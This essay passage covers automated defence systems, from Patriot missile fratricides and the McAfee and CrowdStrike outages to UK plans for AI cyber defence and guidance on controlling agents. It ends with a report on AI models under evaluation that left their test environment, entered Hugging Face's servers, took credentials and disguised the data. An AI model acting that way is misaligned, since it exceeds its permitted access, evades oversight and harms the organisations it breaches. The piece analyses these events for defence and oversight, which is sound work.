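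Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement even when there are reasons to doubt it. Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, worried about his crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. He asked researchers how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

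Hawley argues that supervising a machine is harder than it looks. An operator who sees the system work correctly for a long time checks it less often and gets less practice doing the job by hand. When something unusual happens, the operator notices late and has to work out what is going on before deciding whether to intervene. One minute is very little time to do this. Hawley concludes that with a poorly trained crew, Patriot is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the official procedure.

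The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had almost no independent information to check the computer against. The symbol and the missing IFF reply both came through the Patriot system, and the communications that might have shown a friendly aircraft on its way home were poor. A person who sees only the machine's output can delay its actions but will rarely correct its errors. A working link to headquarters would help such a person more than extra training.

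*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, treats Patriot as a case of automation bias caused by an organisation's policies and procedures. The Army had cut training and crew experience after the Gulf War, and Hawley had warned it in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. *Machine Failing* puts more blame on how the Army and its main contractor, Raytheon, developed the software. Soldiers tried it out only when it was too late to change the basic design. On this view, even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. The Tornado evidence fits this explanation better because the criteria were wrong before the crew began operating the system.

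Giving people more control would not eliminate such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets returning to their carrier and hit one, whose crew ejected. Task & Purpose reported that the ship had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the investigation found that the commanding officer had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain awareness. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reported that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average.

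In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack. All six crew members survived. Early reports blamed ground-launched missiles, but The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired at all three. If so, the pilot made the same kind of error three times with no automated battery involved.

### When waiting is fatal

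There is a good argument for letting Patriot fire automatically. In the last days of the Gulf War, a software timing error kept a battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A crew that waited too long could produce the same result. In 2003, none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths, and commanders had feared that some might carry chemical warheads.

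Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a large missile attack requires a high level of automation, because operators who insisted on checking everything could be overwhelmed. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of combat. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done.

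Whether to fire depends on the probability *p* that the target is hostile, the harm *L* that a hostile target would do, and the harm *F* of shooting down a friendly one. Firing is worthwhile if:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Patriot engaged ten objects as ballistic missiles, and nine were, so the probability *p* that such a target was real was about 0.9. Firing made sense as long as a missile that got through would do at least a ninth as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft. A warhead heading for a barracks easily meets that test. For anti-radiation missiles, *p* was probably far lower. If it was 1 in 100, the missile would have to do 99 times as much harm as the mistake, which is implausible for a weapon aimed at one radar. The case for automatic fire was therefore strong for ballistic missiles, but a short wait would have been better for anti-radiation missiles.

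### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are orders that tell military units when and against what they may use force. The US military's standing rules allow a unit to defend itself against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or others they protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. In Iraq, US forces also used a standard called positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that a target was a legitimate military one.

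Somebody has to decide whether the facts satisfy these terms. For the Tornado, the evidence of hostile intent was the computer's classification. The Patriot crew were entitled to defend themselves against an incoming missile, and they fired because the computer had classified the Tornado as one. The British board concluded that the rules for anti-radiation missiles were not robust enough to prevent this.

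Positive identification requires evidence that a target is hostile. A missing reply to an identification signal isn't enough, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. An AI defender that treated every agent without valid credentials as hostile would make the same mistake as a missile battery that fired on an aircraft because it didn't reply.

Some of the recommended remedies do not depend on better judgement in the final minute. The Defense Science Board proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and the cockpit warning to cover every type of IFF failure. The check after take-off could have revealed the Tornado's fault hours before the Patriot crew saw the aircraft.

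### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgement in deciding where, when and how to use the weapon, and do not have to approve every shot.

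The directive also has more concrete requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes those on training, displays and testing, while DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) mentions limits on where a weapon operates and the ability to terminate its use. Patriot's record in 2003 shows what each is meant to prevent:

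| Requirement | Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Test that the weapon functions as intended | Tests had revealed that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had not corrected this |
| Train operators to understand its limitations | Crews learned to trust the software, and their training left out the fault that the tests had found |
| Make the controls readily understandable | In Hawley's account, an order meant as preparation caused a launch |
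| Limit where it operates | Planners wrote the return routes for aircraft without allowing for the positions of the batteries |
| Allow termination | Operators could stop a shot, but the Tornado crew had a minute and little independent information |

The first row is the most worrying because testing did find the problem. A duty to test does little good unless a bad result stops deployment or at least changes the training. Hawley has a similar doubt about requiring human control. Patriot had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and he thought people often treated it as met if someone was sitting at the console. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" could be interpreted just as loosely.

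Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless the weapons qualify for an exemption. One exemption covers human-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous to handle otherwise. These weapons may target only objects, not people. The 2023 revision added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are also exempt.

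The exemption for local defence makes sense because such weapons have to act quickly and usually cover a small area. But Patriot's automatic mode seems to qualify when it protects an occupied base, and Patriot shot down two crewed aircraft that it had classified as missiles. The exemption removes only one check, because exempt weapons still have to meet the testing and training requirements.

The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a military AI that deleted other AI systems over a network, even if that AI raised the same questions about testing and human judgement.

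### Changes in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon apparently published no update by the September 3 deadline. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn about the risks of revising the directive quickly. Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks if the new version shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators.

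The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would put requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons into law. If Congress passed the bill, the Pentagon could no longer remove those requirements by revising its own policy. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

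Analysts also disagree about what the directive should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Patriot's record in 2003 supports that argument, because its interceptors worked well and the errors came from the classification software, the identification equipment and the communications.

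Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, and a group of government experts has met there since 2017. The talks have not produced binding international rules, which the United States and Russia have both resisted.

### When nobody is aboard

If the target is a drone, a mistaken shot kills no crew, so *F* in the formula above falls and firing on weaker evidence becomes reasonable. Drones are also cheap enough to send in large numbers, which strengthens the case for an automated defence.

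Greater autonomy in a target can force a defender to respond more severely. US forces use a handheld jammer called the Dronebuster, which a soldier points at a drone to disrupt its satellite navigation or the radio link to its pilot. Many commercial drones respond to a lost link by hovering, landing or flying home. If the drone turns out to be a hobbyist's, the owner will often get it back undamaged, so jamming is close to reversible. But a drone that steers itself by camera has no pilot's link to cut and may not need satellite navigation, so the defender may have to destroy it.

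Patriot can do that too, as its newer versions can engage loitering munitions, drones that circle an area before diving at a target, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. But the defender still has to establish that nobody is aboard. Both Patriot crews thought they were firing at missiles, and so did the crew of the Gettysburg. A rule that allows quicker fire at uncrewed targets is only as safe as the method for telling which targets are uncrewed. People may also be on the ground below, and an interceptor that misses could hit something else, as the F/A-18 case showed.

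Hostile intent is also harder to judge. A crew can try to radio a pilot and ask what the aircraft is doing, but an autonomous drone may have nobody to answer. The defender then has to infer the drone's purpose from its flight path, which may look much the same whether the drone is lost, filming or spying. Working out who is responsible is also hard, since the drone's owner may be far away and unknown.

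The Pentagon is now pressing for faster action. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum from Hegseth dated November 5, 2026, instructs officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". The instruction covers permission to use the equipment, not individual shots, and the memorandum keeps a role for legal review. Recording the risks of delay is sensible, but officials should record mistaken engagements and near misses just as carefully. Otherwise commanders will have a growing record of reasons to act faster and much less evidence of when they should have waited.

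## Automatic security software: McAfee, CrowdStrike and Britain's Cyber Shield

Security software on ordinary computers makes far more decisions than any missile battery, most of them without human approval. Unlike Welchia, it runs with the owner's consent. Two of its worst failures began with routine updates, one from McAfee in 2010 and the other from CrowdStrike in 2024.

### McAfee and the Windows file

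In 2010, antivirus programs relied heavily on definitions, which are descriptions of known malicious software that vendors sent to customers every day. On April 21, McAfee released definition set 5958, which included a description of the W32/Wecorl.a virus. The description was so loose that, on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, it also matched svchost.exe, a file that Windows uses to run many of its basic services.

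McAfee's software blocked and quarantined the file svchost.exe as it would a virus, which made the computer shut down, according to *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, a notice from Microsoft staff. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that day that machines were repeatedly restarting or losing their network connections. Malware often hides inside the svchost.exe process, so there was some reason to suspect it. Al Huger, who worked for another antivirus company, commented under the article that everyone wanted more aggressive detection and that this led to such errors.

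A basic test should have caught the mistake, since Windows XP with Service Pack 3 was a very common setup in offices. 404 Tech Support, drawing on McAfee's chief executive and a visiting McAfee engineer, reported that an engineer had changed the company's test environment to match a government defence customer's, and nobody had changed it back. The definitions therefore passed tests on machines unlike most customers'.

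McAfee estimated that the update had affected less than 0.5% of its business customers. This is a share of companies, and there seems to be no reliable count of the computers affected. McAfee also told Krebs on Security that it knew of no significant effect on home users, but several of the site's readers disputed this.

McAfee had withdrawn the update by the time it issued a statement, just under five hours after the release. It then supplied a small file to suppress the false detection, corrected definitions and a tool to restore svchost.exe. ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* included McAfee's warning that anyone who saw the alert should not restart the computer before repairing it.

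Delivering the repair was harder than making it. Many companies used a central McAfee tool to update all their computers at once. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reports that this tool seemed to have spread the bad definitions faster, and that it could not undo them because the affected machines had lost their network connections. Somebody had to go to each machine. The quarantine had disabled the connection that administrators needed to reverse it, even though quarantine is supposed to be reversible.

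### CrowdStrike and the missing input

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a customer's computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see almost everything and an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike occasionally releases new versions of the program, and much more often sends out small files of detection rules, which it calls Rapid Response Content.

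On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out a rules file that crashed Windows. It reversed the update at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the file crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, the figure given in Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Airlines, hospitals and banks were among the customers that lost their systems.

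CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the sensor and a type of rule introduced that February. Rules of this type could compare 21 pieces of information about a computer's activity, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the last position, so the sensor never tried to read the missing item. One of the two new rules released on July 19 required a particular value there. The sensor tried to read a 21st item, read past the end of its list into other memory, and crashed the computer.

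The fault had passed through every check that might have caught it:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor software | No step compared the number of items a rule expected with the number supplied |
| Twelve automated test cases | Every rule in them had a wildcard in the 21st position |
| Stress test in March 2024 | The test rule accepted any value |
| Four earlier rules in real use | None of them needed the 21st item |
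| Validation of the new rules | The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 items |
| The sensor while running | It did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list |

The success of the four earlier rules was the most misleading of these. CrowdStrike cited it as one reason for trusting the new rules, but the earlier ones had never used the broken part.

Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Computers that crashed on startup often could not download the correction, so technicians had to start many of them in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. By July 29, ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online. The company added the missing check on the length of the list, corrected the number of items and wrote tests that use a specific value in each position. It also hired two outside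 companies to review its code and began testing every new rule, where previously it had stress-tested only a sample of each type.

### A wrong judgement or a faulty defender

McAfee's software judged a harmless file hostile, which was a false positive on an enormous scale. The CrowdStrike sensor crashed without judging anything hostile, so the July 19 failure would not affect its measured precision. A defender could therefore identify hostile systems perfectly and still bring down the network it protects.

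The remedies differ too. A short list of files that the software was forbidden to remove would have prevented most of the damage in 2010. Human approval might also have worked, since an administrator asked whether to quarantine the same Windows file on every office computer would have had some reason to hesitate. Neither measure would have helped in 2024, because the sensor took no action that a person could have refused. Human judgement could have helped only before CrowdStrike released the file.

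Both faults were in data updates, which the companies could distribute faster than new software. CrowdStrike stresses in its review that Rapid Response Content "is not code or a kernel driver". That is technically correct, but the content determined what privileged code did on millions of machines. The equivalent for an AI defender would be its written instructions, its examples of hostile behaviour and the threshold at which it acts. An operator could change one sentence of those instructions in seconds, and the change should have to pass the same tests as a new version of the model because it might affect the defender's behaviour as much.

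### Why identical copies fail together

Copies of a program make the same mistake wherever they meet the same conditions, unlike people guarding different buildings, who make different mistakes. An average error rate can hide these shared mistakes.

Suppose a defender runs on a million computers and each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling any given computer. If the failures are independent, every update disables about 1,000 computers, which is annoying but something an organisation can plan for. If all the copies share one fault, 999 updates in 1,000 do no harm and the remaining one disables all million computers. The average is 1,000 computers per update in both cases, but only a shared fault can disable all of a country's hospitals on the same morning.

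A good record is also weak evidence against a shared fault. If one update in 1,000 is disastrous, a vendor has about a 90% chance of releasing 100 updates without a disaster. Testing an update on many identical computers adds little evidence, because it affects them all in the same way.

AI defenders that all run on the same model would have this weakness in their judgement as well as their code. Using different models for different customers would help to the extent that the models make different mistakes, but it would cost more and give operators more systems to understand.

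### Staged release

The usual protection is staged release, in which a vendor sends an update to a small group of machines, waits to check that they still work, and then sends it to larger groups. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor this way. Its own staff used a new version first, followed by customers who had volunteered, and other customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike applied none of these steps to the rules files, so customers who had chosen to stay on an older version still received the faulty file if that version was 7.11 or later.

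CrowdStrike now also releases rules in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them. If it had sent the July 19 file to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The wait between stages has to be long enough for someone to notice a failure. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to reverse the update, so ten-minute waits would have helped much less unless an automatic check had halted the release.

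Waiting has a cost, because the remaining customers go without the new protection. Let *q* be the chance that an update is seriously faulty, *D* the harm it would do if everyone received it at once, *s* the share of that harm that staging would prevent, and *w* the harm that attackers would do during the delay. Staged release is worthwhile if:

*q* × *s* × *D* > *w*

If an update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that would crash 8.5 million machines, and staging prevents 99% of the crashes, the left side is about 840 machines. Staging is then worthwhile unless the delay lets attackers do at least as much harm as crashing 840 machines. The July 19 update was meant to gather information on possible new attack techniques and was not an emergency response, so *w* was probably close to zero and CrowdStrike had little reason to hurry.

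During an outbreak, holding back a remedy for several hours could do more damage than the occasional bad update. WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, spread by itself to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers in 2017, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). A vendor could reasonably keep a faster route for such emergencies, as long as it did not start sending ordinary updates that way.

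Staging also works only if the first machines to receive an update resemble the rest. McAfee's false positive occurred only on Windows XP with Service Pack 3, so a first group without such machines would have shown no problem. Staging doesn't help much with a fault that stays dormant, either. If the same kind of text could mislead every copy of an AI defender, a staged release might finish months before anyone wrote such text.

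### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Some security products already do more than quarantine files. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender XDR, can lock employees out of their accounts and cut computers off from the rest of a company's network without prior human approval. Defender XDR collects signals from a customer's computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications. Public information about how the feature works comes mainly from Microsoft.

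The system combines related alerts into a single incident and acts when it classifies the incident as an attack in progress, such as ransomware run by human criminals or the takeover of a business email account. It can disable a user's account, which shuts out an attacker who has stolen the password. It can also contain a computer by having other machines that run Microsoft's software block communication with it, even if the contained computer does not run that software itself. For important machines, such as the servers that handle a company's logins, Microsoft offers containment that blocks only certain kinds of traffic.

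Microsoft says its system acts only when it has high confidence, which it attributes to the number of signals the system combines and to its researchers' continuing review of incidents. Customers have little way to check this, because they would need to know how many of the system's actions were mistaken and how Microsoft found out. If 99% of actions were correct, a company that experienced ten a year would lock out an innocent employee about once a decade and would probably be satisfied with the product. Across all customers, 100,000 actions would include 1,000 mistakes.

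The mistakes should usually be easy to undo. An administrator can see on the incident's page what the system has done, re-enable an account or release a computer from containment, and find past actions in a central log. Customers can also exclude particular users or groups of devices from automatic action, although Microsoft advises against excluding users because the system will not automatically stop an attacker who takes over an excluded account.

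That advice is sound for most accounts, but a company needs at least one administrator whom the defender cannot lock out. Otherwise a false positive could lock out the person who would have corrected it, much as McAfee's quarantine cut the connection that computers needed to get the fix. The exempt account is an attractive target, so it needs unusually strong protection, with people watching every use of it.

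People are on the loop at best, since an account may already be disabled when they first hear of the incident. This seems reasonable for a narrow action that takes minutes to undo, but it is a much weaker precedent for a defender that deletes things or chooses its own methods.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

Britain wants to extend automatic defence from single companies to the whole country through a project called Cyber Shield. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, announced the project in May 2026. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reported that she wanted it operational within five years, covering energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, published its outline on July 7.

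The plan pairs two kinds of AI agent. Red agents look for weaknesses in a network by probing it as an attacker would, while blue agents defend it in real time. They would operate under the control of the organisations that own the networks, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC listed six functions that the system needs:

- AI that is reliable and explainable enough to make changes to live systems
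- Agents in separate organisations that can work together securely
- Automatic discovery and repair of weaknesses
- Rapid sharing of information between organisations, so that one can contain a threat that another has found
- Scanning of important British internet addresses
- Automatic countermeasures on a national scale, such as blocking known malicious web domains

The scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC acknowledged that some functions need significant research progress. It plans to start with network defenders in government and critical industries, but gave no timetable in July.

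Leaving each organisation in control is sensible because a hospital usually knows better than a national agency which hospital machines can safely be disconnected. It is less clear who would decide in a national emergency. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes agents that could run national operations on behalf of the UK or act under the authority of individual organisations. An electricity company might want to keep a control system connected when a national operation required isolating it.

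Separate control would also do little to prevent shared mistakes if the agents used the same model or acted on one another's warnings. If one hospital's agent wrongly reported a software supplier's domain as malicious and every other agent immediately blocked it, the error would cause a national outage within minutes. Staged release could apply to warnings as well as software, with a few organisations acting on each warning before the rest. This would lose some of the speed that sharing warnings is meant to provide.

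Security professionals interviewed by Computer Weekly mostly welcomed the plan but doubted that it could be delivered. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio said old equipment and slow patching would keep defence from running at machine speed, whatever the agents could do. He also questioned whether public bodies could afford it. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, which trains security staff, asked what would happen to all the weaknesses the agents found. Michael Jepson, who runs security tests at CybaVerse, thought that organisations' failings were mostly basic ones, such as weak passwords and poor monitoring, and that an AI agent would not flag many of these as technical flaws.

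Events over the summer give Jepson's doubt some support. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins goes further on his blog, MalwareTech, and rejects the idea of fighting AI with AI. Attacks at machine speed are not new, since WannaCry spread without human direction long before modern AI agents existed.

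This is a good argument against panic, since cheap measures would stop many attacks, but it is less convincing as an argument that nothing has changed. WannaCry used the same flaw everywhere, and Microsoft had issued a patch for it two months before the attack. An AI agent can look for a different weakness in each network it enters, so a single patch would not stop it.

### Why defenders cannot use AI as attackers do

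In September 2026 the NCSC, which is building Cyber Shield, published a careful account of the difficulty, *One does not simply defend agentically*. Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, begins the paper with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones.

Chismon argues that an attacker's software gets a clear signal of success, while defensive work often has none. An exploit works or fails, and malware contacts its operator or doesn't, so an automated system can try something, see the result and try again. But if nobody breaks into a company this month, its defences may have worked, or nobody may have tried.

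The second step is that an attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, while a defender's mistake can disrupt the live systems it is trying to protect. A patch can disable the connection that employees use to work from home, and a new firewall rule can stop a business from taking orders. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that caused the same outage, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". He concluded that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it.

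A simple calculation shows how strong the second step is. Suppose that an attacking agent has a 1% chance of success each time it tries, and a defending agent has a 1% chance of causing an outage each time it acts. If the attempts are independent, then after 100 of them the probability of at least one such event is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacking agent with this reliability is useful because it has a 63% chance of getting in, but a defending agent with the same reliability is dangerous because it has a 63% chance of having caused an outage.

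The first step is somewhat weaker. Attackers also need to avoid detection and do not always know whether they have been noticed. Some defensive tasks have clear results, such as whether a repaired flaw can still be exploited. Defenders can also rehearse on a copy of their own network, which attackers seldom have. But the rehearsal is less reliable if the copy is inaccurate. McAfee's definitions passed their tests in an environment that no longer matched most customers' computers.

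Chismon's conclusion that a person must weigh each action also seems too broad. Automatic attack disruption shows that companies already let software take certain actions first, and a person who had to approve every blocked login would approve most of them without thinking. His own framework allows for this. It judges the risk of automating a task by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Those measures give very different results for three kinds of automation:

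| Measure | Summarising threat reports | Disabling one user's account | Sending a rule to every customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One document | One person | Possibly millions of machines |
| Impact of a mistake | An analyst may be misled | Someone cannot work | Machines may crash |
| Criticality | Usually low | Depends on the person's job | High, since customers include hospitals |
| Predictability | Errors vary, but the analyst can check the reports | Good | Poor until someone tests the rule |
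| Reversibility | Easy | Minutes, if an administrator is available | Very slow if machines cannot restart |

Chismon recommended starting with low-risk tasks such as the summaries. He considered safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem and told organisations not to wait for it. He said the NCSC would soon publish a research agenda. Attackers had not yet fully exploited the imbalance he described. Martin noted that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

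### What the government's own trials found

The UK government has tested frontier models on the safer part of the job, finding weaknesses without changing anything. Its *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials in which teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month to search their published source code. The teams had access to models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, and each built its own tools.

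The teams identified 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per weakness. Some were critical. One would have let an outsider run code on a system that supported an important digital service, just by posting a comment in the right place. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The low price leaves out the staff's time, which was probably the larger cost. The total of 407 includes weaknesses that the departments already knew about and had mitigated. The case study gives no figure for false alarms, so the precision of the searches is unknown.

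How the teams organised the work mattered more than which model they chose. One team passed each codebase through six AI stages, with each stage challenging the one before. In one case, the system downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked every line before reporting a problem. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then had models investigate the results and look for minor flaws that could combine into a serious one.

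The main bottleneck was human review, because the agents produced possible findings much faster than people could check them. This makes Marriott's question about what Cyber Shield would do with its discoveries more relevant. It also suggests that defenders will get better at finding problems before their operators get better at deciding what to do about them, and that operators will be tempted to let the defender decide.

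The trials offer little evidence on whether that would be safe, because a false positive in a search of published code wastes an hour of someone's time but doesn't interrupt the service. The next phase will add more departments, more models and unpublished code, but the aim is still to find weaknesses, not to disable anything.

### Guidance on controlling agents

An AI defender is an agent with a great deal of access, so the general advice on agents applies to it. The NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued such advice in May 2026, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The NSA, one of the American agencies involved, summarised this advice as introducing agents gradually, monitoring them closely and keeping people accountable for them.

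The NCSC followed with more specific interim guidance in August, after several incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the guidance tells organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and write down the lines it must not cross. Written instructions are not enough by themselves, so the agent should also run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach. It should have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires and credentials that expire quickly. Organisations should protect its logs against alteration, and may want to run it only in office hours at first.

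Some of this is difficult to apply to a defender. An agent that must be able to isolate any computer in a company needs power over all of them, and attacks can happen at any hour. One compromise would be to split the work between two programs. The agent that examines suspicious material could have no power to disable anything itself, and could instead send requests to a much simpler program that carries out a short list of permitted actions. The simpler program could also refuse unusual requests, such as isolating 500 machines in one minute.

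This separation matters because defenders must read material that attackers wrote. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) reported that attackers could turn popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against their own users while the agents were doing defensive work. Another risk is that a model hosted by an outside company may refuse to help during an incident.

The NCSC also encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace, for example by including identifying information in outgoing messages. This would help a defender recognise a harmless agent and find someone to contact if it misbehaved. As with the Patriot crews' identification signal, a missing identifier would be only weak evidence that an agent was hostile, and a hostile agent could try to fake one.

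Finally, the guidance says that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Stopping the program may not be enough, so operators should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the underlying model. If the agent is a defender, an attacker might try to use the off switch to remove the network's protection, so only a few people should have access to it. The switch must also work without their accounts or the network, because the defender may have disabled either one.

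## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security evaluation left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Unlike the British trials, this was a live attack, and Hugging Face used AI to detect it and work out what the models had done.

### Weak signals over a weekend

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first obtained data from one of Hugging Face's production servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that their last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. The intrusion therefore lasted about two and a half days. Roughly 17,600 actions were recorded from July 9 onward, 7,677 of them on Saturday.

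Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how the company detected the intrusion. A language model triages its security records, separating the few events that may matter from the daily noise. The connection between several suspicious events revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that this had happened "earlier this week", so the company probably detected the intrusion on Monday.

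The company's other security software had picked up parts of the attack earlier. According to noze, the system did not combine these signals while the attack was under way, or give the alerts the urgency they deserved. SANS's *SEC536*, a course page from a security training organisation, adds that each of the early probes fell below the threshold for calling someone.

Bayes' theorem shows how much a defender loses by judging such signals one at a time. It can be written in terms of odds:

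odds after the signals = odds before × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

Each *r* is how many times more likely a signal is during an intrusion than at other times. Suppose an intrusion is under way in one of every 100,000 server-hours, and each signal is ten times more likely in those hours. After one signal, the chance of an intrusion is about 1 in 10,000, which is too low to justify waking an engineer. Six signals in the same hour raise the chance to about 91%.

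The formula assumes that the signals are independent, both when there is an intrusion and when there isn't. A new software release might make every server behave oddly and set off all six signals at once, and together they would then be little better evidence of an intrusion than one. A language model may help because it can read the release notes as well as the alerts, but it could also too readily attribute the alerts to a harmless cause.

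Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This may matter more than faster software. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the agents went from running code on one part of the system to controlling several clusters of servers in less than 13 hours. That is very fast for an intrusion, but someone paged on Saturday morning could still have acted in time.

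SANS also recommends planting fake credentials and servers, because agents have trouble telling them from real ones. Legitimate users have almost no reason to use a fake credential, so a single use is much stronger evidence of an intrusion than a strange network request. This use of decoys is milder than the Mantis counterstrike because it only raises an alarm.

### Reconstructing 17,000 events

After detecting the intrusion, Hugging Face had to work out what the intruding agents had reached and which credentials they had taken. Its responders ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. These analysis agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face reported that this took hours instead of the usual days.

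The intruder had disguised much of its data, and noze reports that a simple scan of the log found only a quarter of the secrets that the responders recovered after decoding the data. If they had replaced only the credentials from the first scan, the other three-quarters might have remained usable. Hugging Face also began replacing credentials more widely as a precaution, which is sensible when nobody knows whether a list is complete.

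The log also contained false leads. SANS describes events full of the agents' monologues and of test code that resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. An analysis agent could easily report such code as a real infection. Hugging Face based some of its conclusions on evidence independent of an AI model's reading of the log. Network traffic records ruled out bulk copying from one internal database, and the company's published software packages still matched their expected digital fingerprints.

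The response divided between people and software roughly as follows:

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Sorting security records and connecting suspicious events | A language model |
| Cutting off network access | The security team |
| Closing the flaws, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials | Staff, presumably with ordinary administrative tools |
| Choosing a model for the analysis | Staff |
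| Decoding the log and rebuilding the timeline | Analysis agents |
| Reporting the intrusion to the police and the public | Staff |

In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the activity, so software may also have helped stop it. But the case is mainly evidence about detection and analysis. Albergotti's view that friendly AI fell short is fair about detection, because the alarm came two days late. The incident hardly tested whether an AI defender could safely disable an intruder by itself.

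### Why commercial models blocked the responders

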